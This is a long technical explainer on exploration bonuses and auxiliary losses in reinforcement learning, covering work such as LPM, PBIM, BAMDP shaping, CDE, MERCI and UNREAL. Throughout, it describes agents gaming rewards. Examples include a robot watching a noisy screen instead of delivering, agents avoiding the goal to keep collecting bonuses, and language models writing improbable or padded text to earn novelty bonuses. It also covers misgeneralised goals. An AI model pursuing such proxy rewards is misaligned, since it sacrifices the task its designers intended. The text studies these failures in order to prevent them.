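Both failures come from treating all uncertainty alike. Some of it comes from the agent's lack of experience (epistemic uncertainty), and some from chance in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty). More experience reduces only the first kind. Information gain is a bonus that isolates it:

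$$\text{IG}(s,a) = H(s' \mid s,a) - \sum_m p(m)\,H(s' \mid s,a,m)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $p(m)$ is the probability the agent assigns, given its experience so far, to a possible set of rules $m$ for the environment. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew the rules.

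Suppose a lever always opens the left hatch or always opens the right one, and the agent considers both equally likely. Its total uncertainty about the outcome is one bit, and knowing the rule would remove all of it, so pulling the lever gives one bit of information. The total uncertainty for a fair coin is also one bit, but knowing the rule would remove none of it, so the information gain is zero, as it is at the blank wall. Furutanpey and Dustdar use an estimate of information gain minus a penalty for random transitions, so the agent explores first and then prefers predictable places. Once there is nothing left to learn, only the penalty distinguishes between its actions, so the wall becomes attractive again unless there is also a task reward.

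Computing information gain exactly requires a probability distribution over all the rules the environment might follow, which takes a lot of computation to maintain with large networks. Ensemble disagreement is a substitute that takes less. Several networks predict the next state, and the bonus is the variance of their predictions, which is high in unfamiliar places. After training on enough random pictures, the networks all predict the same average picture, so the bonus fades even though their errors remain large.

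Another solution is to reward improvement in the predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version learning-progress monitoring (LPM). One network predicts the next observation. A second network, $g$, predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the difference:

$$b_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

$o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the logarithm of the first network's current mean squared error. If the expected error was 0.4 and is now 0.1, the bonus is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. The bonus is zero for random pictures if their error stays at 0.4. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero when the agent has learned nothing.

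They tested LPM in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 states to visit, once without noise, once with a wall of random pixels, and once with an idle action that replaced the view with a random photograph. LPM visited 1,348 states on average across the three conditions, 7.6% more than the next-best method. In a second test, agents controlled a car in a valley and could trigger random observations. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share each agent visited:

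| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise sharply reduced exploration with ordinary curiosity. It also reduced exploration with RND, even though RND doesn't predict future observations, probably because each random observation is new. LPM's exploration fell the least, but without noise it explored less than several simpler methods. With noise, LPM's lead over the ensemble is uncertain because LPM's results had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points across five runs.

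In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

### Comparing 24 objectives

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 objectives in agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Each agent explored without a task reward while its world model trained on what it experienced. The researchers then measured how well the agent could learn a task by practising inside that model, with or without further experience of the task itself.

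The researchers sorted the objectives into three families. Nine curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Four entropy objectives reward visits to rarely seen regions. Eleven competency objectives reward the ability to produce distinguishable outcomes. For each family, they took the four best objectives with the most favourable type of world model and averaged their ranks over six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

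Never Give Up did especially well in Craftax, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. After five million steps of free exploration and 500,000 steps on the task, it scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained only on the 500,000 task steps. An agent without free exploration needed about 3.1 million task steps to match it. That comparison excludes the five million exploration steps, so the method is an advantage overall only if several tasks can share the world model or if experience without a task is easy to collect.

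Simple objectives often did as well as complicated ones. Plain prediction error in the world model's own features improved later learning by 17.7% on average over nine settings, compared with 12.8% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Never Give Up, which adds episodic memory to RND, raised the improvement from 20.1% to 23.8%. Proto-RL, an entropy method, had the largest gain of these methods at 25.8%, although entropy methods ranked below curiosity methods overall.

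The study doesn't settle which bonus is best. The researchers chose each family's best four objectives using the same results they then reported, and four of the six tests used the same simulated walking robot. Agents explored on intrinsic reward alone, so the results give little evidence about adding a bonus to a task's reward, and no test included a noisy television. The best objective can also depend on the measure. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained simulated fruit flies with 20 objectives and compared them with real flies. The best match was a competency method that learns a set of distinct skills.

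### Where curiosity runs out

Long games with many rules are harder than Atari games. Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) say in *GameBoyWorlds* that curiosity alone cannot clear the GameBoy games in their benchmark, which include Pokémon and Zelda titles. They instead used curiosity to search for events worth studying. An agent earned a bonus for screens unlike those it had already seen, but it often learned a single route to one surprising event, such as entering a new map. They therefore trained new agents that earned no bonus for screens earlier agents had found. A language model that can read images then used the most surprising clips to write a guide to each game.

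With these guides, the language model completed 88% of short tasks in Bomberman Pocket, up from 72%. In the first Deja Vu game, however, its completion rate fell by 29% in relative terms. The average across all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%. Curiosity-driven exploration found unusual events, but the resulting advice was not reliably useful.

### Choosing a bonus

Before choosing a bonus, a designer should check whether the task needs one, by training an agent with ε-greedy exploration on the same budget. If that agent regularly finds reward, a bonus may only distract it. Otherwise, the choice of bonus depends largely on where the environment's randomness comes from and whether the agent can trigger it.

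| Bonus | What the agent earns it for | What happens at a screen of random pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count or pseudo-count | Seldom-seen states | Persists if each picture counts as a new state |
| Forward-prediction error | Outcomes it fails to predict | Persists if the features include the picture |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | Can persist while new pictures keep looking unfamiliar |
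| Ensemble disagreement | Outcomes on which its networks differ | Fades as the networks converge on the same average |
| Learning progress | Predictions that are improving | Fades once the predictions stop improving |
| Never Give Up | Observations new to this episode, especially if rare in training | Can return each episode if the features include the picture |

A designer can test whether randomness will hold an agent's attention by leaving the agent in front of a random source and plotting its bonus over time. If the bonus levels off above zero, the agent has a lasting reason to stay. Plotting the bonus in ordinary places shows whether it fades before the agent finds the task's reward. When the agent has to pass through familiar places to reach new ones, an episodic bonus, which resets at the start of each episode, may be worth the extra memory.

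A novelty bonus can also lead an agent into danger. Once the RND agent had collected all the reward it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent had rarely experienced them. Falling down the stairs is also rare for a real robot, so the designer needs a separate limit on damage before adding a novelty bonus.

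## Keeping an exploration bonus from replacing the task

A tiny bonus can make the corridor robot abandon its delivery. If the screen gives a steady bonus of $b$ per step, watching it forever is worth $100b$. That is more than the delivery is worth when $b$ exceeds roughly 0.009, which is less than a hundredth of the delivery reward.

The designer might hope that the robot would watch for a while and then deliver. With a steady bonus, that is never the best policy. Watching for $n$ steps and then walking to the door gives a return of

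$$(1 - 0.99^n) \times 100b + 0.99^n \times 0.914$$

This is a weighted average of the returns for watching forever and for delivering immediately, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. As the designer raises $b$, the best policy switches abruptly from delivering immediately to never delivering.

### Tuning, fading and capping the bonus

The simplest remedy is to multiply the bonus by a weight and reduce the weight until the bad behaviour stops. But the safe weight depends on the details of the task. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, watching forever is worth $1000b$, and the threshold falls to about 0.001. A weight low enough to be safe may also be too low to help the robot find the door.

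Another option is to give the bonus a large weight at first and then fade it out. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes PIES, which lowers the weight on a shaping reward until it reaches zero. From then on the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the policy that earns the most reward is also the best one for the task, but the agent no longer gets any help from the shaping reward. The schedule also has to suit the task. If a robot spends the whole fading period at the screen, it will still not know the way to the door when the bonus runs out.

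The designer can also cap the total bonus per episode. Suppose the screen gives a bonus of 0.1 per step, up to a total of 0.5. Watching forever now has a return of only 0.49, so delivering is better. But the best policy is to watch for five steps to collect the full 0.5 and then deliver, for a return of about 1.36. The cap therefore ensures that the robot delivers, but doesn't prevent the five-step delay.

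### Keeping the task's objective separate

A designer can avoid the trade-off by training two policies. One explores to earn the bonus. The other learns from the explorer's experience but trains only on the task reward, so the bonus can't change what it should do. The bonus can still ruin the experience that the task policy learns from. If the explorer never leaves the screen, for example, that experience won't include the door.

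*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) uses several exploratory policies, each with its own intrinsic reward. Each has two value estimates, one for its intrinsic reward and one for the task reward. The algorithm trains each exploratory policy with the intrinsic estimate. It uses the task estimate to calculate how changes to that policy would affect the task reward, and passes this gradient back to a base policy. If one exploratory policy gets stuck at the screen, another may still reach the door.

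Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, instead keep the combined reward but add a constraint. Let $J_E$ be the expected return from the task and $J_{E+I}$ the expected return from task and bonus together. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization, aims to solve

$$\max_\pi J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi')$$

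The agent may collect bonuses only if doing so does not reduce its task reward. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ can enforce this constraint, as it can a limit on collisions, by multiplying the weight on the task reward by $1 + \lambda$. If the screen gives a bonus of 0.1 per step, watching it forever returns 10, so delivering is better once $(1 + \lambda) \times 0.914$ exceeds 10. That requires a $\lambda$ of about 10, which has the same effect as cutting the bonus to the 0.009 threshold.

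Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so Chen and colleagues turn the constrained problem into one that alternates between a minimisation and a maximisation. Solving the constrained problem exactly would guarantee the best task return, but a practical algorithm only approximates the solution. Forbes and colleagues, who propose a rival method, point out that this kind of automatic tuning doesn't generally preserve the best policies and needs extra networks and settings.

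### Taking the bonus back at the end

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the rival method, lets the agent earn its bonuses as usual and then takes them all back on the last step of the episode. If $F_n$ is the bonus at step $n$ and the episode has $N$ steps, Forbes and colleagues replace the last bonus with

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n+1-N} F_n$$

The powers of $\gamma$ make the deduction for each bonus larger the earlier the agent received it, which exactly offsets the discount on the last step. Suppose the corridor robot watches the screen for a 50-step episode at 0.1 per step. Its first 49 bonuses have a discounted total of about 3.89. The last step subtracts 6.36, which is also 3.89 after discounting, so the robot's return is zero. A robot that delivers still gets its usual return of 0.914, whatever bonuses it collected on the way.

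This is a form of potential-based shaping, but the potential depends on the whole run instead of the current state. Forbes and colleagues proved that the method leaves the set of best policies unchanged if the bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. Prediction error and RND meet this condition, but empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence its future, does not. The episode also has to end, because a robot that watches forever in a corridor with no time limit never has to give back the bonus it collected.

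Deducting earlier bonuses at the end of an episode can mislead an agent while it is learning. Suppose the robot receives a bonus of 0.2 for each of its first nine steps to the door. On the tenth, it receives 1 for the delivery but loses 1.89 to offset the earlier bonuses, so completing the task gives it a reward of −0.89. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the recent average bonus from each new one. The bonuses and deductions then average about zero, and the agent has less reason to avoid the end of an episode.

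They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent gets a task reward only for reaching the goal. The bonus was $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is a weight and $n is the number of times the agent has visited a state in the current episode. Each cell below gives the number of training steps before the agent reliably reached the goal, followed by its average episode length after that.

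| Type of bonus | Weight 0.005, discount factor 0.99 | Weight 0.02, discount factor 0.995 | Weight 0.025, discount factor 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Never | Never |
| Ordinary | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Never | Never |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

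The normalised version helped most where the ordinary bonus most often changed the best policy. With the smallest bonus, the agent given the ordinary version learned faster, perhaps because the PBIM agent learned that bonuses were worthless before it had solved the task. The reported spread is across 16 parallel processes, so it is a poor guide to how much separate training runs would differ.

In a second test, an agent had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The task was easy without a bonus, and the researchers added RND partly to see whether PBIM could neutralise a harmful one. Agents with ordinary RND or unnormalised PBIM failed to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those without a bonus. On a longer cliff, agents with normalised PBIM earned more reward over ten runs than those without a bonus, but none of the agents learned a reliable route.

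A later, longer paper by Forbes and colleagues describes a broader family of conversions, some of which outperformed PBIM. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) removes several of the earlier assumptions and reports that, in a difficult environment, its method outperformed others that preserve the best policies.

### Shaping over the agent's whole history

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to PBIM in *BAMDP Shaping* because it cancels every bonus within the episode, even though what an agent learns in one episode can be useful in the next. They use the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which a state includes everything the agent has observed during training as well as where it is now. A policy in this model is a complete learning algorithm, because it determines how the agent acts after any possible experience.

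They split the value of such a state into two parts:

- The value of opportunity is the return the agent could expect from its current position if it had learned nothing since training began. Standing next to a door that is known to give a reward has a high value of opportunity.
- The value of information is the additional return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. Searching an empty part of a maze has value because it narrows the search. Random pictures on a screen have none, because they don't help the agent earn more.

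Most widely used algorithms neglect the value of information. In an example by Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar can eat a weed for a reward of 21 per step, or crawl, for a reward of −5, to a bush that has a 10% chance of offering 150 per step. With a discount factor of 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 420. An algorithm that assumes the caterpillar will stay at the bush whatever it finds there values the trip at 280, so the caterpillar never goes. But if the caterpillar can return to the weed when the bush is empty, the trip is worth about 600. An exploration bonus can make up for this mistake, but it fails when it rewards something that is a poor guide to value, as prediction error is when the agent faces a screen of random noise.

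Lidayan and colleagues keep a bonus from changing the goal by assigning every history $h$ a potential $\phi(h)$ and giving the agent a bonus of $\gamma\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$. They proved that this form is necessary and sufficient to guarantee, in every environment, that the best learning algorithm stays the best. This result applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves how an agent learns.

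The test was a game with two levers, one that gave a reward 90% of the time and one that did so 10% of the time. The agent had ten pulls to find and use the better lever. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever rewarded it first. A bonus equal to the change in this number sped up meta-learning and still led to the best strategy. When the bonus was the number itself, agents learned to stick with the first lever that rewarded them, even if it was the worse one.

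Ordinary reinforcement learning needs further conditions, because an agent usually maximises its return over one episode, not over all of training. The potential at the end of the episode then remains in the agent's shaped return. Lidayan and colleagues proved that this eventually stops mattering if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a potential must level off, after which no policy can gain much by raising it. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises the shaped return loses less than $\epsilon$ of the task return, though the result doesn't establish when that point comes. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, or that the agent receives the remaining shaping rewards at once when an episode stops early.

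Suppose one of 100 levers gives a reward of 10, and the potential is the number of different levers tried. With a discount factor of 0.9, pulling a new lever earns 0.9 more in shaping reward than pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull earns the same shaping reward of −10, so only the real reward distinguishes between them. In the experiment, agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without it and then settled on the right one. Other agents received a bonus for varied behaviour, which never levelled off, and they kept switching between the right lever and others.

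Lidayan and colleagues also used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Each step costs 1. They compared three added rewards:

- Paying for the car's current distance from the bottom produced agents that avoided the goal so that they could keep collecting.
- Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back.
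- Using a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far as the potential helped the agent reach the goal sooner, since rolling back doesn't lower a record.

The same approach can stop a curiosity bonus from replacing the task. In a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end, agents with an ordinary prediction-error bonus reliably learned to watch the television once the weight on the bonus reached 4. The researchers replaced the bonus with two potentials. One was a fixed model's error in the current state, and the other was the best accuracy a learning model had reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. These agents found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus and kept collecting it. But the researchers wrote the fixed model by hand, with an error of 0 in the starting state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so it also guided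 the agent towards the reward. A learned model might give a less helpful signal.

### What the guarantees leave out

These theorems concern the policies that earn the most reward, which training may not find. Unnormalised PBIM has the same guarantee as the normalised version, yet its agents never learned to reach the goal in two of the three DoorKey settings. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm that is nearly optimal with their shaping is nearly optimal without it, but this doesn't cover an agent that stops training far from the optimum.

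The theorems also don't cover what a trained agent does in new situations. Suppose one agent has learned to approach doors and another to approach anything unfamiliar, and both walk straight to the door in the training corridor. They earn the same task reward, so a guarantee about optimal policies doesn't distinguish between them. In another building, the second agent might walk past the door to look at something new. A bonus could make this outcome more likely because it changes which experiences the agent learns from, even if the bonuses add up to zero.

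Finally, the guarantees protect the task reward, not the purpose behind it, so they do nothing about a robot that arrives without its parcel.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning often settle early on a few ways of solving problems, so researchers have tried adding exploration bonuses. But text can be novel in many ways without being useful. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that if the bonus rewards improbable words, a model can raise its score by writing incoherent text.

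Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use a bonus of this kind. For an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens to a question $q$, it is the average surprise of the tokens under the model's own policy:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

An answer made of tokens that each had a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, while one made of tokens with a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30, whether or not it makes sense. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the task reward $r$:

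$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

The weight $\omega_t$ changes during training, $\alpha$ scales the bonus and $\kappa$ sets the cap. If $\omega_t$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 4 and a wrong answer earns −1, a wrong answer gets at most −0.75 in total, however surprising it is, while every right answer gets at least 1. This cap suits language models because each whole answer receives a single reward. In the corridor, where the reward is zero until the last step, the cap would remove the bonus from every earlier step.

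In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 48.2% both with plain GRPO and with a bonus whose weight stayed constant. Gradually reducing the weight gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule, and keeping it high early on before abruptly removing it gave 50.6%. With the bonus, the model also remained more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whereas under plain GRPO this difference gradually disappeared.

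Capping the bonus can fail when GRPO normalises rewards within a group. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and earn −1, but their bonuses differ slightly, the bonuses account for all the variation in reward. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences, so the model learns from that group only to give more surprising answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, avoid this by adding their bonus after normalisation. Their method, MERCI, uses a second network to estimate how often the model has produced similar text. The bonus can raise a positive advantage or shrink a negative one by at most half. In a group with two right answers out of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, and the bonus can raise that only to −0.29, so training still makes the answer less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, their advantages are zero and the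 bonus has no effect. This prevents the model from pursuing novelty alone, but the bonus also doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

Before applying the cap, MERCI filters the bonus in three steps:

1. It keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each answer, such as the top 30%.
2. It discards isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes bonuses for irrelevant material, such as pointless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters written only to earn the bonus.

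On six mathematics benchmarks, MERCI raised the average accuracy of a model trained with GRPO from 40.5% to 42.2%. Without the third filter, accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the result with no bonus. The filter depends on the designer recognising the irrelevant material, so a model could still find a kind of novelty that the filter doesn't cover. MERCI also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in many attempts, from 65.8% to 67.4%. Some of these gains come from only a few problems. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the share rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of three questions.

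Dai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used different models and benchmarks, so their results don't show which bonus is better. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares such bonuses on a shared benchmark. They also note that most methods use fixed settings that may not carry over to other tasks. They suggest that using one policy to explore and another to do the task might help language models too.

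## Training the network on predictions that carry no reward

Exploration bonuses are part of the reward, so an agent may pursue them instead of the task. An auxiliary loss, such as the corridor robot's error in predicting the next camera image, avoids this problem because it trains the network without changing the reward.

### Where the gradients go

In a typical design, shared layers called the encoder turn each observation into a list of features. Separate output layers, called heads, use those features to choose an action, estimate the state's value and make the extra prediction. Training minimises a combined loss:

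$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c_V L_{\text{value}} + c\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

Each head receives a gradient only from its own loss, while the encoder receives gradients from all three.

To see why the robot gains nothing from easy predictions, let $\ell_\theta(\tau)$ be the prediction error on a run $\tau$. The average error depends on the weights in two ways, because they determine both the predictions and where the robot goes:

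$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[\ell_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell_\theta(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Following the first term improves the predictions for runs that have already happened, while following the second makes runs with small prediction errors more likely. An auxiliary loss uses only the first term. Rewarding the robot for accurate predictions would add the second, and a curiosity bonus adds it with the opposite sign.

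The auxiliary loss can still change the robot's behaviour as a side effect. Suppose the policy multiplies a feature by 0.5 to get the log-odds of moving right rather than left. If the auxiliary loss raises that feature from 1 to 1.4, the probability of moving right increases from 62% to 67%, whether or not the view on the right is easier to predict.

This kind of training is most useful when rewards are rare. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues point out in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that when every reward in a run is zero, the policy gradient is also zero, even if the agent has just watched another agent open a door. The encoder can still learn about doors because the prediction error is not zero.

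Some designers separate the two kinds of training completely. In *Beyond Isolation* (2026), the encoder learns only by predicting rewards, state changes and the ends of episodes, and the policy then learns from the resulting features.

### UNREAL

The best-known early system of this kind is UNREAL, which Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, built on A3C, a policy-gradient method that runs many copies of the environment in parallel. Its loss was

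$$L = L_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{VR} L_{VR} + \lambda_{PC} \sum_c L_Q^{(c)} + \lambda_{RP} L_{RP}$$

The three added terms train the network on recent experience stored in memory:

- **Value replay** ($L_{VR}$) gives the value estimate extra training on past steps.
- **Pixel control** ($L_Q^{(c)}$) divides the centre of the image into a 20 × 20 grid. For each cell $c$, the network learns how much each action could change the pixels there over time.
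- **Reward prediction** ($L_{RP}$) uses three consecutive frames to predict whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples lead to a nonzero reward, however rare such rewards are in the game.

Pixel control resembles an intrinsic reward, because the network learns the value of changing each cell. But the agent never acts on those values, which only shape the features that its main policy uses. The reward predictor also only shapes these features, so training it on a biased sample of rewards can't distort the agent's value estimates.

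On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes and games, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for A3C alone. It reached A3C's best performance in about a tenth as many steps. On 57 Atari games it averaged 880% of the human score, but a few very high scores raised that average, and the median was 250%. These figures come from the three best training runs on each level or game, though UNREAL was also less sensitive than A3C to the choice of settings.

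In three mazes, training the network to reproduce its input image sped up early learning but led to worse final scores than using no auxiliary loss. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that reproducing the whole image puts too much emphasis on irrelevant detail. Predicting changes in the image worked better, and learning to control those changes worked best. The researchers also tried feature control, in which the network learns how to activate its own hidden units, and it improved performance on the one level they tested.

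### Predicting features

A network can avoid irrelevant pixels by predicting its own future features. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the loss

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \big|f_p(\phi(x_t, a_t)) - \phi(x_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, $x_t$ the observation, $a_t$ the action, and $f_p$ a small network that predicts the next features. The encoder produces both the features given to $f_p$ and the target features, which *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) identifies as a source of difficulty. An encoder that gave every observation the same features would make the loss zero while discarding all information. Designers usually hold the target fixed during each update, which makes this collapse less likely.

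In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, self-prediction was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The training method also matters, since Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that learning long-run predictions one step at a time usually produces different features from learning them from complete runs.

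Successor features are long-run predictions of this kind. For a fixed policy, they give the discounted sum of each feature the agent expects to encounter:

$$\psi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \phi_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, the value of a state is $w \cdot \psi(s)$. Suppose the corridor robot has two features, one that is 1 when it enters the door and one that is 1 on every step. For a robot that walks straight from cell 0, $\psi$ is (0.914, 9.56). With a reward of 1 for the door, the value is 0.914. If the designer later subtracts 0.02 from the reward on every step, the robot can compute the new value, 0.914 − 0.02 × 9.56 = 0.72, without taking another step. This is the value of the old policy, which may no longer be the best one.

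### When prediction adds little

A network may learn what it needs from reward alone. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested this on tasks where the reward depends on a hidden state the agent has to track, such as a running count. On simple tasks, training the network to predict the true hidden state added almost nothing, because PPO had already recovered it. This training helped more on harder tasks and with a weaker learning algorithm.

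On one of the harder tasks, the researchers added a clue to the observations that revealed the state 10% of the time. Agents trained to predict the clue reached a reward of 0.93. Agents that saw the clue but didn't predict it reached 0.90, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, not the auxiliary loss.

### Language agents that learn from consequences

When a language model works as an agent, for example by browsing a website, the result of each action comes back as text. The model can be trained to predict this text with almost no extra work.

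Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained agents on such results without any reward. They began with recordings of expert behaviour and used a method they call implicit world modelling:

1. At each state $s_i$ in the recordings, the model proposes several alternative actions $a_i^j$.
2. The researchers carry out each action and record the state that follows, $s_i^j$. If the agent enters an invalid date on a flight-booking site, for example, this state includes the error message.
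3. The model learns to predict these results by minimising
$$L = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$
4. The same model then learns to imitate the expert's actions.

They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The method beat imitation alone in every case. The largest gain was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a question-answering benchmark, the gains were only 0.9 to 3.3 points. In unfamiliar versions of ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 63.3% to 78.1%.

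In a second method, the model saw the results of both actions and explained in writing why the expert's was better. Training on these explanations helped more with planning, raising the largest model's success rate on a travel-planning benchmark from 17.2% to 32.2%. When the researchers later added reinforcement learning on three benchmarks, models trained with either method still outperformed models that had only imitated experts.

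Other researchers add the prediction loss during reinforcement learning. *ECHO* (2026) trains agents that type commands into a computer terminal. It adds the model's error in predicting the terminal's output to the usual GRPO loss on the model's own tokens. The added term needs no extra data or model runs, and it roughly doubled the single-attempt success rate on the TerminalBench-2.0 benchmark.

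Much of a web page or terminal output is irrelevant to the agent's next decision, just as much of an image was irrelevant to UNREAL. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore had the agent identify what it needed to know before acting. Predicting targets built from relevant past experience worked better than predicting the whole next observation.

### Is the prediction responsible for the gain?

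Improved performance after this kind of training doesn't prove that the agent benefited from understanding its environment. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model, using a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026). Unlike an auxiliary loss, this method has the model write a prediction and rewards it for accuracy. But the model can't earn more by choosing predictable actions, because the actions come from existing recordings.

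Che and colleagues compared training on the true next observation with two controls. In one, the target was a real observation from a different step. In the other, a coin toss decided the reward. They then tested the models on ALFWorld with a list of possible actions:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
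| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-toss reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Most of the improvement remained even when the model learned false predictions. When the model had to write its actions without a list, training on true observations gave the lowest success rate in one attempt, 9.0%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched observations and 14.3% for coin tosses.

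Part of the explanation may be that training made the model produce more usable actions. With the list, the untrained model failed to carry out an action on 63% of steps, compared with 14% to 20% for the three trained models. The trained models also considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less.

Accurate prediction may still be useful despite this result. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), Che and colleagues found that models that represented the state of a Rubik's cube more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that predicting the results of the alternative actions helped more than using those actions only as examples of what to avoid. But neither their paper nor *ECHO* reports a control that paired actions with mismatched results, so it is unclear how much of the gains in either paper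 came from learning true consequences.

### Effects on the learned goal

An auxiliary loss doesn't change which policies have the highest return, but training a small network on it may improve predictions at the expense of some return, because both tasks use the same layers. Even without this trade-off, the loss could affect which of several equally rewarded policies the agent learns.

Suppose the corridor robot's preference for moving right is a weighted sum of two features. The first is positive when the door is on the right and negative when it is on the left. The second is always positive. In training, the door is always on the right, and the features have values of 3 and 1. If both weights start at zero, each update changes them in proportion to the features, so the trained weights are $3k$ and $k$ for some positive $k$.

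In training, the preference for moving right is $3 \times 3k + 1 \times k = 10k$. With the door on the left, it becomes $-9k + k = -8k$, so the robot goes left to the door. If the features instead have values of 1 and 3 in training, the preference is still $10k$. But with the door on the left, it becomes $-k + 9k = 8k$, so the robot goes right, away from the door.

An auxiliary loss for predicting the door's location might strengthen the first feature, while one for predicting the robot's own movement might strengthen the second. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests a similar risk with UNREAL. Too much weight on pixel control could favour features linked to large visual changes and indirectly lead the agent to seek out such changes.

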